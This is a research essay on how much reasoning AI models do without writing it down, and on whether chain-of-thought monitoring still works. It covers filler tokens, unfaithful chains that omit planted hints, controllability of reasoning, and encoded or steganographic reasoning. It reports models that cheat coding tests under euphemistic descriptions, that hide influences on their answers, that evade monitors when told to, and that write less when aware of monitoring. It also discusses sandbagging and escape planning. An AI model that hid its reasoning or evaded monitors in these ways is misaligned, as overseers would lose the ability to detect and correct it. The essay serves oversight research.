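| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 accuracy | Astra accuracy | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting sabotage from an agent's actions | 56% | 54% | 2.6 hours |
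| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract pattern puzzles | 1% | 55% | 5.7 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| KenKen, a number puzzle on a grid | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |
| Looking up facts over several hops | 63% | 100% | Too easy to tell |

(For the sabotage benchmark, accuracy means the share of sabotage caught when the model may raise false alarms on 1.5% of harmless cases.)

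Astra can often solve a mathematics problem that takes a good student twenty minutes, but it usually fails at a KenKen puzzle that takes one minute. The longest horizon in the table is for a task on which Astra did no better than GPT-5.5. That horizon probably reflects how long people take to read logs more than how deeply either model can think.

The researchers suggest comparing GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes with Astra's typical horizon on the separate benchmarks, which is only a few minutes, instead of with the 2.5 hours from the raw fit. That would hide most of the improvement, because the benchmarks on which Astra got nearly everything right have no usable horizon and are left out. Comparing accuracy avoids this problem. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its scores were 19.5 percentage points higher on average. The two models had different instructions, and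 GPT-5.5 answered each question eight times while Astra answered once, but the researchers doubt that these differences matter much.

The 24-minute horizon for mathematics is close to the institute's 30.9 minutes. The results support each other only weakly, because both come from competition problems and contamination could have raised both.

### How much planning fits into half an hour

Readers of the September estimate disagreed about how worried to be. One argued that even four minutes of human thought is plenty of time to wonder whether to escape and to think of harmless-looking ways to look for a route, and that a model could have such thoughts repeatedly during a long task. Another argued that if AI companies are moderately competent, 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough to plan far ahead, get past good monitors or copy the model out of the company. This reader was not sure that the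 companies are that competent, and found the trend more alarming than the current figure.

The uneven results give little reason to assume, as both readers do, that a model can handle planning tasks as long as the mathematics tasks it can do. Sudoku and KenKen require weighing alternatives in the same way planning does, and Astra is weak at both puzzles. But much planning is routine, and a model that has read thousands of accounts of how people hide things may not need to devise a scheme from scratch.

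Subramani prefers to think about harmful acts in terms of hops, and guesses that deliberately doing badly on a test takes up to three. Doing so while people use many techniques to detect it would take a moderate to high number, and escaping or taking over would take a lot. If these guesses are right, Astra could do the first without written reasoning, but perhaps not the others.

For the planner in the bus scaffold, leaving a rival manufacturer off a list is closer to the first of these than to the last, because it takes only one preference and one omission. A model with a horizon of a few minutes could presumably have done it too, so the recent increase in horizon matters more for schemes with several parts, where an early step makes sense only because of a later one.

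### Extra tokens that say nothing

For the estimates from the 37 benchmarks, Astra answered directly after the question. Its scores on some of them rise when researchers put meaningless text between the question and the answer.

Filler tokens, such as a count from 1 to 300, are part of the prompt, so the model doesn't choose them and can't use them to write anything down. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog explained that the model can use attention to process the question at each filler position, then draw on the results at the position that produces the answer. Filler placed before the question would be useless, because the model can't attend to later tokens.

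To multiply 47 by 86, for example, a model could compute 40 × 80, 40 × 6, 7 × 80 and 7 × 6 at four different positions, since none of these products depends on another, and add the results in a higher layer. Adding 300 filler tokens gives an 80-layer model 24,000 more places to do such work (300 positions with 80 layers each).

The longest chain of steps is still 80 layers, because filler doesn't carry results back to the first layer. If a model is asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", it could use 300 extra positions to search for the singer in parallel, but it couldn't start looking for his mother at any of them until it had identified Stevie Wonder. More positions may still make the model more likely to identify him early enough to find his mother in the remaining layers, which would explain why filler helped Gemini 3 Pro with Greenblatt's hop questions.

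*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two early models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than without it on common tests of mathematics and general questions. It also warns against extending this result to larger models, which might learn to use filler even if these two could not.

By late 2025, Greenblatt had found that counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots, Latin placeholder text and repeating the problem several times worked about as well. The effect went back at least to Claude 3 Opus, so developers had been selling models with this ability for well over a year before anyone described it.

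A reader suspected that the model was responding to the instructions, which said that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem". This may only have signalled that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt reran the test with different wording. Accuracy was 51.1% when the filler was described as distractor tokens and 50.4% when it was not described, so the wording made almost no difference.

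Greenblatt first described the result as a basic form of metacognition, because the model seems to decide what to think about at each filler token. Others replied that extra parallel work explains the result without any such decision, and Greenblatt agreed that the claim had needed more caveats. The problems involve a lot of arithmetic, which is easy to do in parallel, and Greenblatt could not rule out that filler helps only with arithmetic. Filler or repetition made the time horizon about 1.3 times as long for the models that could use it. Another commenter on Redwood Research's blog had found no significant gain from filler with DeepSeek-V3, an open model.

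Astra gains about twice as much as Opus 4.5 did. The table shows the change in its score, in percentage points, on three of the benchmarks.

| Filler | Competition mathematics (77.1% without) | GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions (89.4%) | Hash (20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting to 10 | +2.1 | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Counting to 50 | +6.5 | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| Counting to 100 | +9.5 | +3.7 | +3.9 |
| Counting to 500 | +12.4 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
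| Counting to 1,000 | +11.6 | +2.7 | +4.5 |

In mathematics, counting to 500 removed more than half of Astra's errors. The gain then levelled off, as one would expect if the problems contain only so much work that can run in parallel. The gain stayed small on the hash benchmark, which the researchers class as a task that needs sequential steps, although Astra had far more room to improve there. On a set of numerical questions about scheming, however, counting to ten lowered Astra's score by 14 points.

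So a time horizon measured without filler tokens can understate how much a model reasons silently in ordinary use. In the bus scaffold, the checker might receive its instructions followed by ten pages of notes. The notes have meaning, unlike filler, but each token in them still gives the model another position where it can work on the instructions.

### Why did Astra improve so much?

Days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model is a looped transformer, a design also called recurrent depth. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune article, describes the reaction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called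 the design "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had needed the chains of thought of several OpenAI models to work out how those models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

Pachocki was replying to this report, which he called confused, when he said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He added that relying on the chain of thought was getting harder, but not because of the architecture. He did not say whether Astra has loops. Raschka thinks it very likely does, but notes that twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.

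People have since put forward several explanations for Astra's silent reasoning, and they predict different things.

OpenAI's staff mostly credit general intelligence for no-CoT scores. Pachocki has written that better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes models much smarter even when they don't reason in words. If so, no-CoT scores should rise along with general ability in every company's models, with or without loops. Raschka finds it natural that more capable models write less, just as a well-prepared student uses less scratch paper in an exam. Nobody thinks Sol's reasoning is hidden, yet GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results.

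The main problem with this view is the size of the jump. Earlier models also became more capable each year, but their no-CoT horizons only doubled. One commentator estimated that Astra's general ability should have given it a no-CoT horizon of five to nine minutes in mathematics, rather than the thirty it reached.

If the loops are responsible, the largest gains should be on tasks with many dependent steps, and knowledge tests should change little, because running the same layers again stores no new facts. A model with the same general ability but no loops should do worse without written reasoning. The benchmarks partly fit these predictions. Astra scored 64 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-1, an easier set of pattern puzzles, and 56 points higher on causal reasoning, but only 8 and 9 points higher on two sets of British school-exam questions. GPT-5.5 had already scored 81%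 and 69% on those exams, so there was less room to improve. But Astra gained only 6 points on Sudoku and 12 on KenKen, which need many dependent steps and left much more room for improvement.

It is also unclear how at most twice the depth could make the horizon more than eight times as long. This could happen if many problems need slightly more depth than Sol has, or if a second pass lets the model use facts it reached too late on the first, as Subramani suspects. Nobody has worked out how a model's horizon should grow with its depth.

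OpenAI states that it is "quite confident" that architecture changes did not cause Astra's greater control over the content of its chain of thought, and adds that this control has increased together with no-CoT ability. This denial does not rule out that the loops contributed to the no-CoT ability itself.

Raschka suspects that Astra owes its strength mainly to better training methods and data. If so, its gains should be uneven, depending on what the training covered. That would fit Astra's results, which are much better than its predecessor's on chess puzzles but hardly better on sudoku. No-CoT ability should also rise during training, while the architecture stays the same. OpenAI saw Astra's control over its chain of thought increase during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Since that control is correlated with no-CoT ability, the same training may have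 improved both.

Contamination can't account for all of Astra's improvement, though it would be the least worrying explanation for an overseer, because Astra would then only be reciting memorised answers. If it were the whole explanation, the improvement should disappear on new questions, success should not depend on difficulty, and filler should make no difference, since a memorised answer needs no extra work. But Astra was far ahead of Sol on questions that Subramani had just made up. In competition mathematics, its success fell as the problems got longer, and filler raised its score by 12 points. Some of the mathematics problems could still have been in its training data, so the true figure for mathematics may be well below 30.9 minutes.

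The other explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different advice. If Astra's silent reasoning comes from general ability, every developer's next models will have more of it, whatever their design, but if it comes from the loops, developers can choose to leave them out. Several experts in Kahn's article were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it much further.

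How tempting that is depends on how much computation looping saves. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison from September 2026, in which researchers gave both kinds of model about the same computation per token, the same number of parameters and the same memory for earlier tokens. The looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. That advantage is much smaller, but still valuable to a company that trains very large models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with precise technical specifications.

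## Written reasoning that leaves out what decided the answer

Outside no-CoT tests, leading models usually write out reasoning before they answer, and an overseer has to decide how much to conclude from it. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers add a patient's opinion to a health question. This shifts Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought look independent of the opinion. The chain is legible, because a person could easily follow these reasons, but it isn't faithful, because it omits something that affected the answer. Its monitorability is also poor, since a second model that reads it has trouble telling whether the opinion affected the answer.

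However, Astra's final answers mention the opinion more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a monitor that reads only the answers does better with Astra. Monitorability depends on what the monitor can read and what it is looking for, while faithfulness depends only on whether the chain of thought matches what happened inside the model.

A chain can also have some of the three properties without the others in different ways. The grading instructions in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) allow a chain in a different language from the prompt to score zero for legibility and still get full marks for containing all the necessary reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a chain may help a monitor even if it doesn't faithfully explain the answer. For example, if the bus scaffold's writer says the choice was based on price when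 the order of the notes decided it, but also remarks on that order, the overseer can follow up on the remark.

### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a chain of thought to reveal misbehaviour. The first is that the model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning, and the second is that it tends to do so even when it doesn't need to.

A model needs to write out its reasoning when a task takes more steps than fit into one forward pass, so fewer tasks require writing as no-CoT horizons lengthen. Even on a hard task, the part the model needs to write out may be harmless. The planner in the bus scaffold might need to write out ten years of running costs, but not its decision to leave out a rival manufacturer.

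Models' tendency to write out their reasoning comes from training. Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its results and not for the contents of its chain of thought, so the chain can contain things that training discourages in answers. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so, and one that wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. But a model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning might stop, perhaps because developers penalise long chains or because it learns that someone is reading them. OpenAI has since found that Astra sometimes writes much less when it has information about a monitor.

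It is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from models needing to write out their reasoning, and how much from their tendency to do so even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues add that the usual tests of faithfulness don't separate the two and mostly use simple questions.

### Cutting a chain short

If a model gives the same answer after half of its reasoning as after all of it, the second half probably made no difference. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this idea to look for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is settled. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, mostly three to six sentences long. They then cut each chain short after its first sentence, after its second,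 and so on, and asked the model for an answer each time.

For each set of questions, they plotted how often the answer matched the original against how much of the chain of thought remained. The area over this curve is zero if shortening the chain never changes the answer, and grows as the model relies more on what it wrote.

| Questions | Area over the curve | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
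|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra questions and less than 10% of the time on easy science questions. On the logic questions, the answer often depended on the chain of thought, but writing it out raised accuracy by only one point.

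Lanham and colleagues also put mistakes into the chains. One problem states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asks what share of the population own at least four. The model's original chain multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model worked out 6% and picked 4.67% from the options, so it was clearly using what it had written. Question sets that scored high on the cutting test also scored high on this one.

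On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often after reasoning than one with 175 billion. On sums, models relied less on their written reasoning as they got larger and as the sums got easier. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* notes that these results come from a single family of proprietary models. Still, they are what one would expect if a model ignores its written reasoning whenever it can answer without it. Lanham and colleagues suggested using a less capable model where faithful explanations matter, which fits Christiano's preference for weaker models in better scaffolds.

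The largest model did not become more accurate when given rows of dots in place of its reasoning, so the benefit that newer models get from filler did not appear in 2023. Paraphrasing the written reasoning also made little difference to accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers. Their tests can show that a chain of thought had no effect on the answer, but a chain that did have an effect may still leave out something else that influenced the answer.

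### Planting a hint

Researchers can check for such omissions by adding an influence themselves. Turpin and colleagues (2023) put worked examples in the prompt that were biased towards a particular answer. If the right answer to every example were option A, for instance, a model might lean towards A. Lanham and colleagues summarise the result: the model's answer followed the bias, while its chain gave a different explanation and never mentioned the examples. An essay on this research, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that if similar prompts lead to different answers because of a feature that no chain mentions, the question can't be shaping the answer only through the written reasoning.

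Turpin and colleagues tested models with no special training in reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) examined models with such training in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, cite both papers as evidence that models omit influences on their answers even without an explicit incentive to conceal them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model demonstrably used a hint in the question but wrote that it saw none.

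More recent figures are better for an overseer who can read the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave misleading hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models and found 10,506 cases in which the hint influenced the answer.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in its reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both its reasoning and its answer | 32.3% |
| Only in its answer | 0.5% |
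| Nowhere | 11.8% |

The reasoning therefore mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the answer did so in only a third. The checker in the bus scaffold sees only the writer's draft, so it would miss most of the influences that the writer mentioned in its reasoning. The results varied widely between models and types of hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete chains of thought as unfaithful. A transformer spreads its computation over many activations at once, and a chain of thought is a single sequence of text, so it has to leave things out. They ran other tests on chains that had failed the hint test. One replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts it as faithful if the answer changes. In some models, more than half of the failed chains were faithful by another measure.

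This is a fair point about what "faithful" should mean, but it doesn't help an overseer who needs to know about the hint. The test with three dots shows only that the chain mattered, and a chain can matter a great deal while still omitting the one influence the overseer would have objected to.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead searches models' answers to ordinary questions for blatantly illogical steps taken without acknowledging them. People confirmed such errors on 2 of 172 questions for the open model DeepSeek R1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 5 of 114 with its reasoning mode on and 13 of 69 with it off. In a separate conversation, Claude without reasoning mode judged the logic faulty in all 13 cases, which the researchers take as a sign that it had known this when it answered. But it also judged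 the logic faulty on 40 of the other 56 questions, so its judgements are weak evidence of what it knew.

### When a model can't do without writing

A model can use a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything, so these experiments mostly test whether models tend to write their reasoning down. In mid-2025 Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied whether models need to. They call a chain of thought a rationalisation if the model scores about the same without it, and a computation if the model scores much better with it. They asked two Gemini models to answer difficult science questions while disguising which science the reasoning belonged to. Neither model could evade a monitor without a significant loss of accuracy.

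METR (2025) repeated the experiment that August with GPT-4o and two Claude models and got much the same result. It used 152 questions on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did more than 50% better with a chain than without. The monitors did not have to be more capable than the models they were reading. Given a disguised chain and an ordinary one, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, would rate the disguised one as more suspicious 82% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 would do so 94% of the time.

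Those rates are good for an experiment but modest for an overseer looking for a few bad chains of thought among thousands. The monitors also raised false alarms when topics overlapped. One assigned a 75% probability that an honest answer about a biological technique contained hidden chemistry, because the technique uses chemical fixatives.

These chains came from models that METR had told to think step by step with their reasoning mode off. With it on, the monitor caught the models almost every time, because they began their reasoning by stating the plan to disguise it. METR warned against taking much comfort from this, because the models had been given the plan, and a model with subtler goals, or one that developers had trained against a monitor, might not write its plan down. The models tended to state the plan but didn't need to, unlike in the earlier failures, where they needed to reason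 in writing.

The title of another METR post from the same month, which Van Deventer and colleagues also cite, sums up this side of the debate: *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. The hint studies and the replies are compatible because models leave out influences they can use without writing them down, but struggle to hide work they have to do in writing.

How much protection this gives depends on how much of its reasoning a model still has to write down. METR's questions came from the same collection as GPQA Diamond, on which Astra now scores 89% with no written reasoning. A leading model would probably no longer need to write out its reasoning to answer most of METR's questions.

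### Astra's monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces tests that measure monitorability directly. A monitor reads part of the record of what a model did and answers a question about it, and the researchers compare its answer with what they already know.

| Type of test | What the researchers know | What the monitor has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They changed something, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change influenced the answer |
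| Process | The problem has only a few valid solutions | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | The output has some property, such as code that cheats on its tests | Whether the model's output has it |

The usual score, called g-mean², is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate,

as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains. A monitor that catches 80% of the cases it should and correctly clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches every case but clears none, so it scores zero.

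OpenAI ran these tests on Astra under ordinary conditions, without encouraging it to hide anything, and used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. On average across the tests, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most chain lengths. This is mostly because Astra writes shorter chains, which often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs. Astra also produces more chains that are empty or nearly empty.

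When OpenAI compares long chains of similar length, Astra's reasoning is usually about as revealing as Sol's. This held on a sabotage test called ShadeArena, on coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, and on health questions with missing evidence. But an overseer has to work with the chains Astra actually writes. With both models set to medium reasoning effort, Astra's chains were substantially shorter than Sol's, and it scored lower on almost every test.

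Length explains only part of why Astra was less monitorable than Sol. On the questions with a patient's opinion, and on a test of destructive actions, Astra was less monitorable even in long chains. In both, its answers shifted, but its stated reasons looked independent of what had shifted them. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra was also less monitorable in short chains of equal length. It tended to describe its workaround as ordinary modular code, while Sol said more openly that it was bypassing the constraint. Asking Astra to write more would not fix this wording, which OpenAI calls mildly euphemistic but doesn't consider proof of deliberate concealment.

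A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this improvement is real, as with the answers that mention the patient's opinion. In ShadeArena, Astra scored higher because it was worse at hiding a violation from the monitor, not because it tried less. On two other tests, OpenAI attributes the difference to the monitor's mistakes about Sol, and on one of them two missed cases accounted for most of the difference. When the monitor could see everything, Astra was still less monitorable than Sol at most lengths, so its more transparent actions did not make up for the loss of monitorability in its reasoning.

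The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than that of earlier models. The institute could generally understand it, but it contains more phrases with no clear meaning, only some of which would make sense with more context. The institute also has early evidence that the reasoning gets harder to read in the later stages of a long task, which make up much of a scaffold's running time. The summaries OpenAI provides in place of the raw reasoning were often missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyberattacks, so an outside overseer who relied on them would have had little to read.

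Other companies' models show some of the same changes. Anthropic says the reasoning of its model Mythos 5 is somewhat denser than that of earlier Claude models and has more jargon. It also says Mythos 5 doesn't always write down that it suspects it is being tested. An overseer who reads only the written reasoning could then mistake good behaviour in a suspected test for good behaviour in general.

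Tomek Korbak, by then at OpenAI, wrote that he was "deeply worried" about the decline, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. He called this kind of monitoring a core part of the company's strategy against misbehaving models, with no good substitute. Micah Carroll, another OpenAI employee, called for developers to agree on limits so that competition doesn't reduce monitorability.

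### Control over the chain

The scores so far describe what models write when nobody tells them what to put in their reasoning. Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability measures whether models can change their reasoning on request. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (March 2026), Yueh-Han, McCarthy and colleagues gave models questions along with instructions about the reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word or use only lowercase letters. According to Van Deventer and colleagues, the models readily followed these instructions in their final answers but mostly failed to follow them in their reasoning. This was reassuring, since a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning presumably can't keep a plan out of it either. But larger models had more control than smaller ones.

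OpenAI used the same benchmark on three of its models. Control is harder to maintain over a longer chain, so the table compares only chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The UK AI Security Institute measured controllability at 48% for Sol and 93% for Astra. These scores differ so much from OpenAI's that a controllability score probably means little without the details of the test, but both sets show the same jump from Sol to Astra. The institute also found that Astra's control weakens considerably over longer reasoning.

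OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide working it needs inside text about something else. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official had a certain nickname and told it to think about anything else. Astra's chain described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, but its answer was still right, because it only had to recall a name and didn't need the chain. In another example, OpenAI told Astra to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. Astra did so throughout, but its calculation was still readable.

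Controllability also varies widely between developers. Van Deventer and colleagues gave eight kinds of instruction to open models from several developers. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with 753 billion parameters, complied 50% of the time, compared with about 8% for Qwen3-32B and about 3% for OLMo-3.1-32B. One commentator's comparison of published scores suggests that Claude models used to have much more control than OpenAI's, and that Astra has now caught up.

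Low controllability scores may be less reassuring than they look. Qwen3-32B begins its reasoning with the word "Okay" more than 99% of the time, even when told to write only in capitals, and so fails at the first word. But a model would not need to change its opening words to hide something in its reasoning. When Van Deventer and colleagues blocked the usual opening words, average compliance rose by about 18 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 20 for OLMo-3.1-32B. When they also put examples of compliant reasoning in the prompt, the total gains were 41 and 34 points. METR (2026) found that a small amount of extra training also raised controllability slightly, and concluded that the models probably already had the ability, but did not show that this made them harder to monitor.

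Whether control makes models harder to monitor may depend on the kind of control. Van Deventer and colleagues compared 12 models using rank correlation, which is +1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. On a test where the monitor had to identify the physics theorems a model used, models better at adding words or changing style tended to be easier to monitor (correlations from 0.29 to 0.74), while those better at leaving things out tended to be harder to monitor (−0.55 and −0.37). Most other tests showed weaker or mixed patterns. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the study covered only 12 models and many of them were close to the top score on the physics test.

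Van Deventer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Haskins and colleagues (2026), who trained models on documents about monitoring. After this training, models with more control over their chains of thought were more likely to obscure their reasoning. Several kinds of control predicted this, but control over capital letters did not.

Astra's alternating capitals may therefore matter less than they seem to. But OpenAI found that Astra's control had increased for all eight kinds of instruction in the benchmark, including instructions to keep relevant words out of the chain. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to, though this finding comes largely from tests designed to make it do so.

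## Reasoning hidden in the wording of the text

When Astra alternates capital and small letters in its chain of thought, a person can still follow the calculation. An overseer would have more trouble with encoded reasoning, where the model uses the text to carry reasoning that differs from what the text appears to say. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) describes two signs of encoded reasoning that researchers can test for. The model does worse without the text, and it also does worse if someone rewords the text without changing its meaning.

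By this standard, Astra's chain about sunlight and a ceramic mug was not encoded reasoning, because Astra didn't need it.

### From shorthand to steganography

A model may use a private shorthand, leaving out words and abbreviating names. Its language may drift during training, until familiar words have new meanings or the text turns into gibberish. It may write in an open cipher, replacing letters or words by a fixed rule, which leaves text that anyone can see is in code. Or it may use steganography, hiding a second meaning in text that reads like ordinary reasoning about the task.

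| Kind | What the reader notices | Is the text load-bearing? |
|---|---|---|
| Private shorthand | Missing words and odd abbreviations | Probably, but the meaning is still easy to work out |
| Drift into illegible text | Strange words, repetition or gibberish | Disputed |
| Open cipher | An obvious code | It can be, but models have reasoned poorly in ciphers |
| Steganography | Nothing | It must be, if the model is to reason this way |

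*Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy of the subject, classifies shorthand as drift and suggests that researchers stop calling drift "steganography". The distinction matters in practice because an overseer can refuse to run a module whose reasoning is gibberish, but has no reason to stop one whose reasoning looks normal.

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, adds "alien reasoning", which uses concepts that no person has. Reading it would be like reading a proof in very abstract mathematics without the training. Readers would know that they didn't understand it, but the text would not be in code, and perhaps it would have no simple translation. Schulz expects this only in very capable models.

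### Shorthand borrowed from people

Developers pay for every token a model writes, so many penalise long chains of thought during training. DeepSeek did this with its open model V3.2, whose reasoning gets terser as it goes on. *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on such changes, describes the model solving puzzles about the order of events named after animals. Early in a chain, the model wrote nearly complete sentences. Later it dropped verbs and the spaces after commas, cut the animals' names to two letters, and occasionally switched to Chinese.

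The abbreviations don't save tokens, though they might look like the start of a more efficient language. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, and the same passage with the names written out took 89. If the length penalty had produced this code, it should be shorter than English. The essay's explanation is that the model imitates the notes people make when they work quickly. Some of the mistakes also look human. In one chain of thought, a Chinese phrase contained a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, which is an easy mistake to make when typing Chinese phonetically. A model inventing a language would have no reason to make it.

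*Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs*, a small one-week project, had a similar result. It trained an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on word problems with a penalty on length. The model learned to shorten people's names to single letters, and chose another letter or symbol when two names would have had the same letter. A reader could still tell which name each abbreviation stood for.

Schulz worries that enough pressure to shorten the text could eventually compress it beyond what people can reconstruct. The essay responds that models' English could become much denser and stay readable, since good essayists pack far more into a sentence than models currently do. But one commenter pointed out that hurried personal notes can be in English and still mean nothing to anyone else. The commenter considered this the most likely way for chains of thought to stop being useful evidence without any model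 trying to hide something.

### Does illegible text do any work?

OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, is the best-known case of drift. Its chains of thought contain strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) proposes six possible causes for such text, which lead to different predictions.

| Possible cause | What we should see |
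|---|---|
| A more efficient language | Removing the strange words lowers performance a lot |
| By-products that training rewarded by accident | Removing them makes little or no difference |
| A way to break out of repetitive thinking | Removing them does some harm, and they come in long runs |
| Deliberate concealment | They are more common when people are likely to be reading |
| Drift that serves no purpose | Penalising them costs nothing |
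| Clashes between learned habits | They appear mainly on unusual questions |

The by-products could arise because reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt slightly more likely, including a stumble that happened to follow a good step.

On science questions, o3 used the word "marinade" 8,344 times as often as ordinary human text does. On questions about its alignment, where a model would have more reason to expect a human reader, the figure was 6,943, so o3 was probably not using the word to hide anything. DeepSeek found that rewarding its R1 model for keeping to one language made it slightly worse at its tasks, which suggests that mixing languages was not pure drift. But the reward would also have stopped the model from imitating a bilingual person's notes, and that alone could explain a small loss.

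Meta's report on one of its coding models fits the idea that gibberish is a by-product of training. Gibberish usually lowered the reward, so it became rarer early in training. It could become more common again later, after some attempts containing it had succeeded.

Bronson Schoen, who led a study that published many of o3's transcripts, has since concluded that the long repetitions came almost entirely from the safety training at the end of o3's training. Before that stage, o3's reasoning was less broken, but its words had already shifted in meaning. Schoen expects such shifts whenever developers reward only results, and suspects that models that reason in clean English have had extra training to keep them doing so. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist disagreed in the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, arguing that no other company's models, including more capable ones, were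 nearly as strange as o3. nostalgebraist also asked what evidence could count against Schoen's view if unseen training can explain every readable model.

Some later OpenAI models also mix languages. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Many of these words fitted the English sentences around them, so a reader who knew both languages could have followed the text. The words were more common when the model was repeating itself.

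### A private language or a faulty server?

The dispute over DeepSeek's R1 shows how easily a technical fault can be mistaken for a private language. For *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a researcher who posts as Jozdien had R1 answer 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored each chain of thought for illegibility. The paper reported an average score of 4.3, with 29.4% of the chains scoring above 7. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran the same code with a different company hosting the model.

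| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

(The remaining answers were partly correct.)

No chain from the new host scored above 5. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies ran the model at the same reduced numerical precision. Since R1 also gave better answers on the new host, the most likely explanation is that the original host had set the model up badly.

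The gibberish does not seem to have helped R1. Of the 60 chains that scored 7 or higher, 42 led to wrong answers. On the questions with the least legible chains, R1 was wrong 78% of the time on the original host and 48% on the new one.

Jozdien found this convincing and accepted that the paper had not supported some of its claims. But illegible reasoning could still be better than no reasoning, even if it is worse than clear reasoning. In another of Jozdien's tests, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, more legible chains were hardly more likely to be correct overall. One way to settle whether illegible reasoning helps would be to stop each chain where it becomes illegible and ask the model for an answer. nostalgebraist suspects that the model would do about as well, but did not test this.

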